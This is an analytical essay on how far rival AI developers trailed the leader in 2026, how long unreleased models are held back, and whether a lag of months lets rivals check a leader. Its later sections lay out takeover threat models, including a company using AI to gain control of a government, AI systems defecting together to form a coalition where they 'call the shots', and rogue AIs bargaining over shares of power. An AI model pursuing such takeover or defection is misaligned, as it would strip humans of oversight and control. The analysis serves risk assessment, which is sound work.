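A leading developer's closest rival is usually another closed developer, not the maker of the best open-weight model. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI was about two months behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), while Moonshot was more than five months behind. The open-weight lag therefore overstates the leader's margin over its closest competitor. Both figures exclude unreleased models, so the real gaps could be longer or shorter.

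### Five American companies in 2026

The table gives each company's best ECI score as of three dates in 2026, using Epoch AI's data from 1 September. The lag in brackets is the time since the frontier first rose above that score.

| Company | 1 January | 1 June | 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 155.1 (leads) | 161.7 (leads) | 161.7 (65 days) |
| Anthropic | 150.0 (147 days) | 157.7 (88 days) | 162.5 (leads) |
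| Google | 153.1 (21 days) | 154.6 (172 days) | 157.1 (161 days) |
| xAI | 146.9 (260 days) | 152.1 (195 days) | 156.2 (189 days) |
| Meta | 133.0 (476 days) | 152.6 (195 days) | 155.2 (189 days) |

The gap between first and fifth place fell from 22 points to 7, mostly because of Meta. Until April, Meta's best score came from the year-old Llama 4 Maverick. The release of Muse Spark on 8 April cut Meta's lag from 19 months to less than five. Google's lag, by contrast, grew. It was three weeks in January, but after releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, Google had no higher score until August.

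Some of these lags depend on tiny differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model on 1 January, scored 149.97, while GPT-5 had scored 150.00 the previous August. If Opus 4.5 had scored a tenth of a point more, Anthropic's lag would have been 86 days instead of 147.

The order of the top two companies is just as uncertain, and they are best described as level over the summer of 2026. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, it led GPT-5.5 Pro by one ECI point, according to ProPakistani. In the September data it led by 0.8 points. But in the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of how long models have led the index, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, so OpenAI would not have lost the lead in June.

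### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Ten more models held the record between o1 and Fable 5, each for 16 to 61 days.

Companies lead for much longer than their models do, because a leading company often beats its own best model with a newer one. OpenAI led from 16 April to 18 November 2025 with four successive models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days, before OpenAI led for another six months with four more models. OpenAI was therefore ahead for most of fourteen months, although no single model led for more than two.

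Anthropic took the lead in June 2026. Mantell and Stewart show Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 169 by 23 October. Anthropic regained the sole lead on 9 November with Fable 5.2, which scored 174. OpenAI's backward-looking lag that day was zero, because it had been tied with Anthropic until then. The score gap was 5 points, or about four months of progress at the trend rate of 14 points a year.

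Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index shows a different sequence of leaders. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported an Anthropic lead in February, when OpenAI was ahead on the ECI. Anthropic later lost first place and regained it with Opus 4.8 at the end of May. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* notes that the model led for only about a week before Anthropic's own Fable 5 overtook it. Claude Opus 5 was first when Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the index on 6 August, though slightly behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI.

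### How many developers are near the frontier

The same ECI data can be used to count the developers within a given lag. This table gives each developer's best model on 13 August 2026, the last release date in the data:

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | leads |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 65 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 161 days |
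| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 161 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 161 days |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 189 days |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 189 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 189 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 268 days |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 310 days |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 371 days |

Counting the leader, two developers were within three months of the frontier, five within six months and ten within twelve. Nvidia was 16 months behind and the French company Mistral was 20 months behind.

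The six-month count is the least reliable. xAI, DeepSeek and Meta missed the limit by about a week, so a slightly longer limit would raise the count from five to eight. Alibaba met it only because Qwen 3.8 Max scored 0.2 points more than GPT-5.3 Codex, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. The three-month count is more reliable because the third-placed developer was more than 4 points behind the second.

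Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported on 17 July that six developers had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index, up from two in early June. Anthropic led with 60, followed by OpenAI with 59, Moonshot with 57, xAI with 54, and Z.ai and Meta with 51 each.

A fixed threshold exaggerates such an increase because more developers pass it over time, even if none of them gains on the leader. A model scoring 50 was 6 points behind the leading score of 56 in early June, but 10 points behind the leader by mid-July. Four developers were within 6 points of the leader in July, still twice as many as in June but fewer than the six that passed the fixed threshold.

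Google was not among the six, although it ranked fourth on the ECI that day, ahead of Meta, xAI and Z.ai. The choice of index can therefore determine whether Google counts as one of the leader's closest rivals.

It is also unclear whether the field is becoming more crowded. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models shrank during 2025. In a review of the third quarter of that year, Artificial Analysis (2025) put four developers at the top of its index and "over a dozen others" only months behind. By the ECI method used here, one developer was within three months of the frontier at the end of September 2025, six were within six months and eight were within twelve. In August 2026, two were within three months, five within six and ten within twelve. The leader had gained a close rival and more developers were within a year of the frontier, but the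 front had not become more crowded overall.

In early September, Google's best score was still about 157, a level the frontier had passed in March. On 13 October it released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Google's measured lag fell that day from more than seven months to six weeks, but Google had made the progress before the release. According to Mantell and Stewart, some partners had been using Argon since 30 September, and Google must have had it before that.

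### Correcting for hold-back time

A developer's hold-back time is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its public release. Outsiders compare release dates, but a contest between developers depends on when each one had the capability. The public lag can be corrected as follows:

true lag = public lag + leader's hold-back time − follower's hold-back time

Suppose a leader starts using a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, 59 days later. A follower has an equally good model on 1 May and releases it on 15 May, 14 days later. The public lag, from 1 March to 15 May, is 75 days. The true lag, from 1 January to 1 May, is 75 + 59 − 14 = 120 days.

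The correction depends only on the difference between the two hold-back times. If both developers wait two months before release, the public lag equals the true lag, even though the public never sees either developer's current best model. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the true lag is shorter than the public lag.

Developers rarely publish the date they first used a model internally. When they do, the date usually refers to an early version, which may be weaker than the released model. If it was weaker, the calculated hold-back time is too long, because the developer did not yet have the released model's full capability on that date.

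### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an early version became available inside the company on 24 February. Staff had therefore been using some version of the model for 42 days before outsiders learned what it could do.

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. In later tests, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic then offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. The company notes that its formal safety policy did not require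 this decision.

According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, the only earlier case of a lab keeping a finished model from the public altogether was GPT-2, which OpenAI initially withheld because it did not know what effects the model would have.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building software exploits. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, which puts the public lag at 143 days, counting from 7 April to 28 August. During those two weeks, Axios reports, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Its hold-back time was therefore at least 14 days, plus however long it had used the model before the announcement:

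| Z.ai's use of GLM-5.3 before 14 August | Z.ai's hold-back time | True lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 143 + 42 − 14 = 171 days |
| Four weeks | 42 days | 143 + 42 − 42 = 143 days |
| Six weeks | 56 days | 143 + 42 − 56 = 129 days |

The first row is an upper limit, since Z.ai had to train and test the model before announcing it. The true lag was therefore plausibly four to five and a half months, which is close to the public lag. On these dates, the hidden part of the lead was at most a month, although Mythos Preview is often cited as proof of a large hidden lead.

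Ordinary customers could not use the model on 7 April, so the public release could instead be dated to 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, if Fable 5 was about as capable. Anthropic's hold-back time would then be 105 days instead of 42, and the public lag would be 80 days instead of 143. The true lag would not change, because the 63 days added to the hold-back time are subtracted from the public lag.

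Public rankings were more misleading while Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview. On 1 June, Anthropic was 88 days behind OpenAI by its best public ECI score. By then it had been using Mythos Preview for more than three months, and it described the model as substantially beyond anything it had trained before. Anthropic may have been level with OpenAI or ahead of it all along, although OpenAI may also have had a better model that it had not released.

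### Other unreleased models

A few other cases give a minimum for the hold-back time, because the developer announced a model or shared it with partners before releasing it:

| Model | First known date | Release | Minimum hold-back time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 20 December 2024, announced | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, given to partners | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
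| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026, offered as a service | 4 November 2026, weights | 12 days |

o3 shows how large the correction can be. The first open-weight model to score higher than o3 on the ECI was Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3's release. Counting from o3's announcement instead adds 117 days, which makes the lag 403 days, or more than 13 months. Any time Moonshot held Kimi K2.5 back before release would have to be subtracted from that. The total may also be too high because the ECI score belongs to the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, which may have been better than the one it announced in December.

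The same correction applies to Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026. If closed developers held models back for 42 days and open-weight developers for 14, the true average would be about five months. If closed developers instead held models back for 117 days, as with o3, it would be a little over seven months. The average open-weight gap is 8 ECI points. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the frontier gains 1.6 points in 42 days and 4.5 points in 117.

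These examples are probably not typical, because companies have particular reasons to publish dates for dangerous or unusually impressive models. Most releases come with no date of first use, so the typical hold-back time could be a few weeks or several months.

Capability indexes provide little information about the effect of unreleased models. Epoch AI's ECI data list one system as unreleased, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician from May 2026, but give it no score. They also include results for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 Pro, but date them to the public release, so an evaluator can test a model early without changing the measured lag. Raschka similarly warns, about the estimates for December 2026, that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

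The hidden lead also varies over time, from possibly nothing just after a release to a whole generation just before the next one. Between 5 February and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a new Opus or Fable model about every 40 days. If it used each one internally for six weeks first, as it did with Mythos Preview, it would almost always have had a better model than the public.

A developer can also use an unreleased model to help build its successor, without giving competitors the same help. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this judgement than it had been for any earlier model.

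### Whether competition forces early release

One reply is that competition keeps developers from holding back a good model for long. Customers move to whichever company has the best product, and an unreleased model earns nothing. Records last between 16 and 61 days, so if a company waits two months, its new model may already be out of date.

The pace of releases in 2026 supports this. Artificial Analysis counted four major launches in eight days in July, by xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a leading model on 5 February. But these clusters could mean either that companies release models as soon as they are ready or that they hold finished models until a competitor acts.

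Mythos Preview is stronger evidence against the reply. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced it, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking and available to the public. Anthropic still did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. It sold Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8 instead, and trailed OpenAI on the public ECI ranking until June. Competition seems to have forced Anthropic to release a good model, but not its best one.

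A weaker version of the reply still holds. Within two months of announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.8, which scored only 3 points lower than Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Verified in CAISI's tests, so the public did not stay far behind for long. Competitors discourage a company from keeping a large lead hidden, because its public product must at least match theirs. This pressure is weaker on a company that can match them with its second-best model, which is also the company whose hidden lead would matter most.

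Governments can also lengthen the time a model is held back, and competition could not shorten that kind of delay. ProPakistani reports that the US directive of June 2026 made both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 unavailable.

### Whether followers hold models back too

Another reply is that trailing developers also have unreleased models, so the release delays on both sides roughly cancel out. Trailing developers do hold models back. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary precautions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits. Moonshot permanently withheld some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

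Trailing developers can also keep their best models closed. Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026 only as a service. It scored 153.6 on the ECI, compared with 151.0 for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time. Judging Chinese developers by their open-weight models would therefore have underestimated them by 2.6 points, or about two months of progress. The open-weight lag would overstate how far they trailed even if Alibaba had no unreleased models.

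However, there is no good evidence that the hold-back times are equal. The documented delays for Chinese open-weight models are about two weeks, but they are measured from the announcement, while Mythos Preview's 42 days are measured from first internal use, so the two figures are not comparable. If Z.ai and Moonshot also use their models internally for a month before announcing them, most of the difference disappears.

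Trailing developers have some reason to release finished models sooner than leaders do. They get attention by appearing close to the frontier, and each week of delay makes their models look older. They also have fewer chips to run a private model while serving customers with another. This suggests that leaders usually hold models back somewhat longer, and that the true lag is therefore somewhat longer than the lag between public releases. The difference seems more likely to be a few weeks to two months than half a year.

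An error of that size matters most when comparing the leading companies. Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's hacking index. If the two are treated as equal, OpenAI's public lag was the 16 days between 7 and 23 April, and its true lag was 16 + 42 = 58 days, minus the time OpenAI held back GPT-5.5. OpenAI was therefore 16 days behind if it had used GPT-5.5 internally for six weeks before release, but 12 days ahead if it had used it for ten.

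## Whether a lag of months leaves rivals able to check a leader

The crowded-world argument is a reply to an older account of how AI might take over. In Kokotajlo's summary of that account, a single project builds a single AI, which improves itself so fast that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a large enough lead, in technology and other respects, to achieve complete world domination.

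The reply infers from short lags that nobody will get that far ahead. It needs four premises:

1. Some rival is now only months behind the leader.
2. A rival will still be only months behind when a leader becomes able to act.
3. A rival months behind is a near-peer, close enough in capability and resources to resist or check the leader.
4. Such a rival would notice an attempt to seize control and would oppose it.

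The evidence supports the first premise for public models. In 2026 the nearest closed rival was level with the leader or about two months behind, while the best open-weight models were two to five months behind on general indexes and up to ten months behind on private tests. Counting unreleased models probably adds a few weeks to two months, so the true lag is still a matter of months.

### Forces that could widen the lag

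A leader could pull away if AI speeds up its research more than its rivals' research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

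The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

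A made-up case shows what a doubling could do. Suppose the leader's pace doubles today and a follower is four months behind. The follower's position a year from now depends on its own pace:

| What the follower does | Backward-looking lag after a year | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 8 months | 16 |
| Speeds up by half at once | 5 months | 10 |
| Doubles its pace in four months, on reaching the leader's present level | 4 months | 8 |
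| Doubles its pace at once | 2 months | 4 |

The measured lag did not roughly double by October 2026, as it would have if the whole frontier had doubled its pace a year earlier and trailing developers had kept theirs. The lag on hacking stayed broadly the same between July and December 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on the Progress Index. Either the followers sped up too, or much of the leader's gain is in models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could fit an unchanged pace with one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The scores of Anthropic's internal models do not fit that explanation.

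If overall progress has doubled in speed, research work must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that faster growth in training compute does not explain the extra progress, so it must come from methods improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods varies with the square root of each, so the work must have sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas get used up first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

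Better models could speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research.

Secrecy would slow the spread of whatever produced the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

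The followers might also slow down. An effective crackdown on distillation, or on renting chips abroad, would remove help that Chinese developers have probably relied on. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding difficulties, perhaps before the end of 2026, with the effect appearing in their models three to nine months later.

### Forces that could hold the lag steady

Ideas tend to leak. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever" and regard only the delay as uncertain. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leader could keep its lead, but came to think that the spread of ideas undermines part of that argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the 2019 post confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas that only the leader has, and the time a rival needs to learn that many.

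Suppose researchers everywhere publish 90 useful ideas a year, and the leader finds ten more that it keeps secret. A rival that learns only the published ideas, and has 30 fewer than the leader, is four months behind, because it gains 30 ideas in a third of a year. If all research then runs ten times faster, the leader keeps another 100 ideas secret over the next year and ends it 130 ahead. But the rival now learns 900 ideas a year and can gain 130 in about seven and a half weeks, so its lag has fallen by more than half even though the gap in ideas has more than quadrupled.

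This effect is weaker if the leader does a large share of the research itself. Kokotajlo thinks a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

A shortage of chips for experiments also limits how much a leader gains from automated researchers. Under Cotra's assumptions, if a company's researchers work ten times faster with the same chips, they find new methods only √10 (about 3.2) times as fast. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

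Research also takes judgement, and models are still weak at it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose what to investigate, the leader will gain less from having the best model.

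Followers can automate their research too. Kimi K3 already matched Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. If a follower's models become useful researchers four months after the leader's did, its lag stays at four months. However, the square-root rule also applies to the follower's chips. A follower with researchers as fast as the leader's but a tenth of the chips would find new methods only about a third as fast.

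The lag therefore seems likely to stay at months while ideas keep spreading and several developers can afford large experiments. It is most likely to grow if one company does much of the world's AI research with models it has not released, which is also when a leader would be most dangerous.

### How fast the transition is

The value of a four-month lead depends on how long AI takes to go from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, a transition often called takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group, cites three categories from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. If a rival goes through the same transition four months after the leader, its position when the leader finishes is:

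| Takeoff | Example length | How far through it the rival is |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 days | has not started |
| Moderate | 1 year | two-thirds |
| Slow | 20 years | 98% |

A rival four months behind the leader would stay almost level with it throughout a slow takeoff, but would be unable to check it at all in a fast one.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a slow takeoff, defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. On this view, weaker AI systems will already have transformed the economy before anyone builds a very powerful one, so a leader would face companies and governments that use AI nearly as good as its own. The growth rates give some support to this argument. An economy that doubles in four years grows 6% in four months, and one that doubles in a year grows 26%, so a rival four months behind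 in economic strength could still resist.

Even a gradual transition to superhuman AI can be quick. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. During the first three years, AI gains an average of 2.2 percentage points a month, so a rival four months behind could automate about nine percentage points less of the economy. Four months would matter more in the final year, because they are a third of the time between human-level and superhuman AI.

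Kokotajlo still defends another part of the 2019 argument, which estimates how long a lead has to be. During the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology was plausibly enough for world domination. If AI brings a similar transformation 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Today's lag of about four months, or 0.33 years, is near the bottom of that range, so it would be enough only if progress were nearly 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

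That estimate is only a historical analogy. A commenter asked whether a leader's ability to dominate might depend on its advantage in ideas rather than its lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and suspected there was a better model based on ideas. If so, a shrinking lag would not show that rivals are better able to check the leader. In the example above, the rival's lag fell from four months to under two while the leader's advantage in ideas grew from 30 to 130.

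### Converting months into length of task

Time horizons give a more concrete measure of what a lag is worth. At the doubling time of 5.5 months that Mozilla estimated, a 4.4-month lag means tasks 1.7 times as long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's newer estimate, a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The same lag is worth more at the faster rate:

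2^(4.4 / 3.6) = 2.3

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the newer growth rate, a rival 4.4 months behind would have a horizon of about 12 hours on the same tasks. This calculation assumes the lag and does not measure how far behind the best open-weight model is today.

If the leader's progress ran ten times faster and a rival stayed four months behind, the gap between them would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, that is 47 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The rival would be too weak to count as a near-peer, even though it was still only four months behind.

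Analysts disagree about how reliable time horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in the doubling time, in either direction, would put the 2.3-fold ratio between 2.2 and 2.6. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But an error that affected two models equally would not change the ratio between their horizons.

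*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that equal ratios between time horizons are not always equally hard to achieve. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relation between task length and difficulty is nearly regular above 30 minutes, where today's leading models are, so a ratio of 2.3 between two of their horizons is probably meaningful.

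The more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Shortening every model's horizon by the same factor would not change the ratio between leader and rival, but slower growth would reduce it. If horizons on real work doubled every eight months, the leader's horizon would be only about 1.5 times as long as that of a rival 4.4 months behind.

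### Longer tasks and more copies

Even a factor of 2.3 can lead to very different results. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, so its chance of finishing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its time horizon. Suppose also that the leader has seven times as many chips, as the United States has compared with China, and runs seven times as many copies:

| Length of task | Leader's success rate | Rival's success rate | Tasks the leader completes for each one the rival completes |
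|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 50% | 20% | 18 |
| 81 hours | 12.5% | 0.8% | 112 |

Real failures are not this regular, but small differences do compound over long projects. This rival has fewer copies, so it can't compensate by trying more often. The shortage matters much less for short jobs. If both models can do a task nearly every time, the leader's advantage is close to the seven-to-one ratio in chips.

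A small overall lag can hide a large gap in the one ability that decides a contest. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review distinguishes a "broad" advantage, across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. GPT-6 Astra could reliably take over AISI's best-defended test network and Kimi K3.1 Pro could not, which suggests what a tall advantage might look like.

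### Power that does not come from the model

A leader with the best model may still lack other things it needs. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate knowledge. In her example, a Stone Age genius struggles all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. She also notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. An AI somewhat smarter than a person would not suddenly have better technology than a whole society. It would also need money, allies and the trust of others, who might refuse to cooperate.

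Grace adds that AI competes with people who have AI tools rather than with unaided people. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022 using the art programs then available. If the public always has tools only slightly worse than the leader's model, the leader may never gain an overwhelming advantage in important work.

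These arguments are strongest against a small number of AI systems slightly better than people. Grace accepts that a large group of AIs could be more capable than a large number of people, and a leader with enough chips could run millions of copies of its model. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues more generally that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the case for catastrophic risk avoids them.

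Grace also expects AI developers to sell their models' work, which would spread the benefits. Anthropic already does this, but it keeps its research methods secret. A company can therefore let everyone use its public models while keeping better models, and better ways of making them, to itself.

How much power the leader needs depends on how it would try to take control. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano thought a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company would not have to fight a government, because it could use AI to help it gain control of one through lobbying and activism. He adds that AI systems might already control the company. A rival army would be no use against a political takeover of this kind.

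### When defence needs less capability than attack

A rival does not have to match the leader if defence is easier than attack. People who run a network can see its code and logs, limit what each program may do, and disconnect machines. They can also fix known flaws without being able to build an attack that exploits them. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to take over AISI's best-defended network, even though it had no active defenders. Grace expects something similar in other kinds of competition, where people soon get better at resisting better advertising and "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys".

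However, a fixed defence has limits, and the same network did not stop GPT-6 Astra. Because an attacker needs only one way in, defenders must protect everything that matters, including systems whose owners are slow to install security fixes.

Whether a lag helps or hurts defenders also depends on which side has the newer model. The preparation time that AISI describes exists only while defenders can use the best closed models. If the leader were the attacker, it could cut off access to its models and keep a better one private. Defenders would then have the older model, and the lag would favor the attacker.

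Some defences hardly depend on AI. A government can order a company to withdraw a model, or it can seize the company's accounts or cut the power to its data centres. The US government had Claude Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026 without needing a better model of its own. This works if the developer obeys and the model runs only on machines the authorities can find.

### Which rivals count as near-peers

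The definition of a near-peer includes resources as well as capability, so developers with similar lags can differ greatly:

| Possible rival | Capability | Resources | Near-peer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, when Anthropic leads | level to about two months behind | its own frontier models and many chips | yes, unless the leader has a large hidden lead |
| Moonshot | two to five months behind on general indexes | far fewer chips, partly rented | perhaps in defence, probably not in a long contest |
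| A company with one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro | the same public model as Moonshot | one group of servers | no, but it could help protect its own network |
| The US government | no frontier model of its own | legal and physical power over American developers | yes, while its orders can be enforced |

Moonshot and the company running its model have the same measured lag, but Moonshot can train a successor and run many more copies. The government has no frontier model but might still be the strongest check of the four. A rival months behind is therefore plausibly a near-peer if it is one of the leading American developers and AI progress continues at today's pace. This is doubtful for the makers of open-weight models, and it would be false for almost any rival if the leader alone began to progress ten times faster.

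### Whether rivals would notice in time

A near-peer cannot check a leader if it does not know what the leader is doing. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. A delay that long would exceed the current lag of the best open-weight models, so rivals could misjudge the leader's abilities by more than the gap between released models.

Even well-informed outsiders can be wrong about how fast a leader is progressing. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR corrected its view after seeing internal data, which suggests that inspections can work. But METR had Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic's redactions prevented competitors from seeing much of what METR learned.

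A leader trying to seize control would have more reason to hide its progress than one preparing a product launch. Some attempts, such as a wave of attacks on other companies' computers, would be hard to conceal. Political influence of the kind Kokotajlo imagines would be easier to disguise because companies already lobby openly, so rivals could see every step without recognising a takeover.

### Whether rivals would oppose the leader

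A rival that recognised the attempt might not act independently. Many trailing models learn partly from the leaders' answers, and developers use similar methods and data. If a hidden fault made the leader's AI turn against people, several rival models might have the same fault. Counting models overstates the number of independent checks when the models resemble one another. If five rivals each have a 60% chance of opposing the leader and decide independently, the chance that at least one opposes it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If they all behave alike, the chance is 60%.

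A model trained on another model's answers need not share its aims. It can learn to write code from those answers and then go through its developer's own training, and the people in charge of it have their own interests. DeepSeek would have strong reasons to resist an American company that tried to take control of China, whatever its model had learned from American ones. The developer's interests matter less if the rival is an AI that no longer obeys its developer.

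AI systems might also join the leader. In a comment on the review, Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which powerful AI systems decide that the time has come to defect together and form a new coalition where they, not people, "call the shots". Having many systems of similar strength would then be a danger, since each new member would strengthen the coalition.

A near-peer could oppose the leader effectively, but whether it does depends partly on what it expects to gain. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 20% chance of defeating the leader and taking everything, and will otherwise end up with nothing. If the leader offers it 30% of what they could take together, it does better by accepting. A stronger rival would have better odds in a fight, but it could also demand a larger share, so it might still prefer a deal.

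Developers and governments under human control are more likely to resist the leader, because they already benefit from the existing order and might not trust the leader to keep a bargain. The crowded-world argument is therefore stronger when it relies on them, and weakest when the competing AI systems are themselves beyond human control. There is little evidence about how such systems would treat one another.

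### Downloaded models

Anyone can use an open-weight model to resist a leader, but it protects nothing until somebody connects it to a system, gives it permission to act and checks that it works. Mozilla and SlashData found that developers' projects with open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of tools for running open models, rather than to the models' abilities.

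Many copies are nevertheless already running. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks alone, a company that hosts models for others, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each long simulated attack, so that daily volume is enough for 400,000 runs of that size. In an emergency, customers could switch some of that capacity from ordinary work to defence.

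Rivals would have to check a leader quickly, and with models that few people have tested for the purpose. AISI's published comparisons cover attack, but not how well a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can defend a network against a stronger model. A test of defence would be more useful for judging whether a trailing model can serve as a check than another estimate of how many months it is behind.
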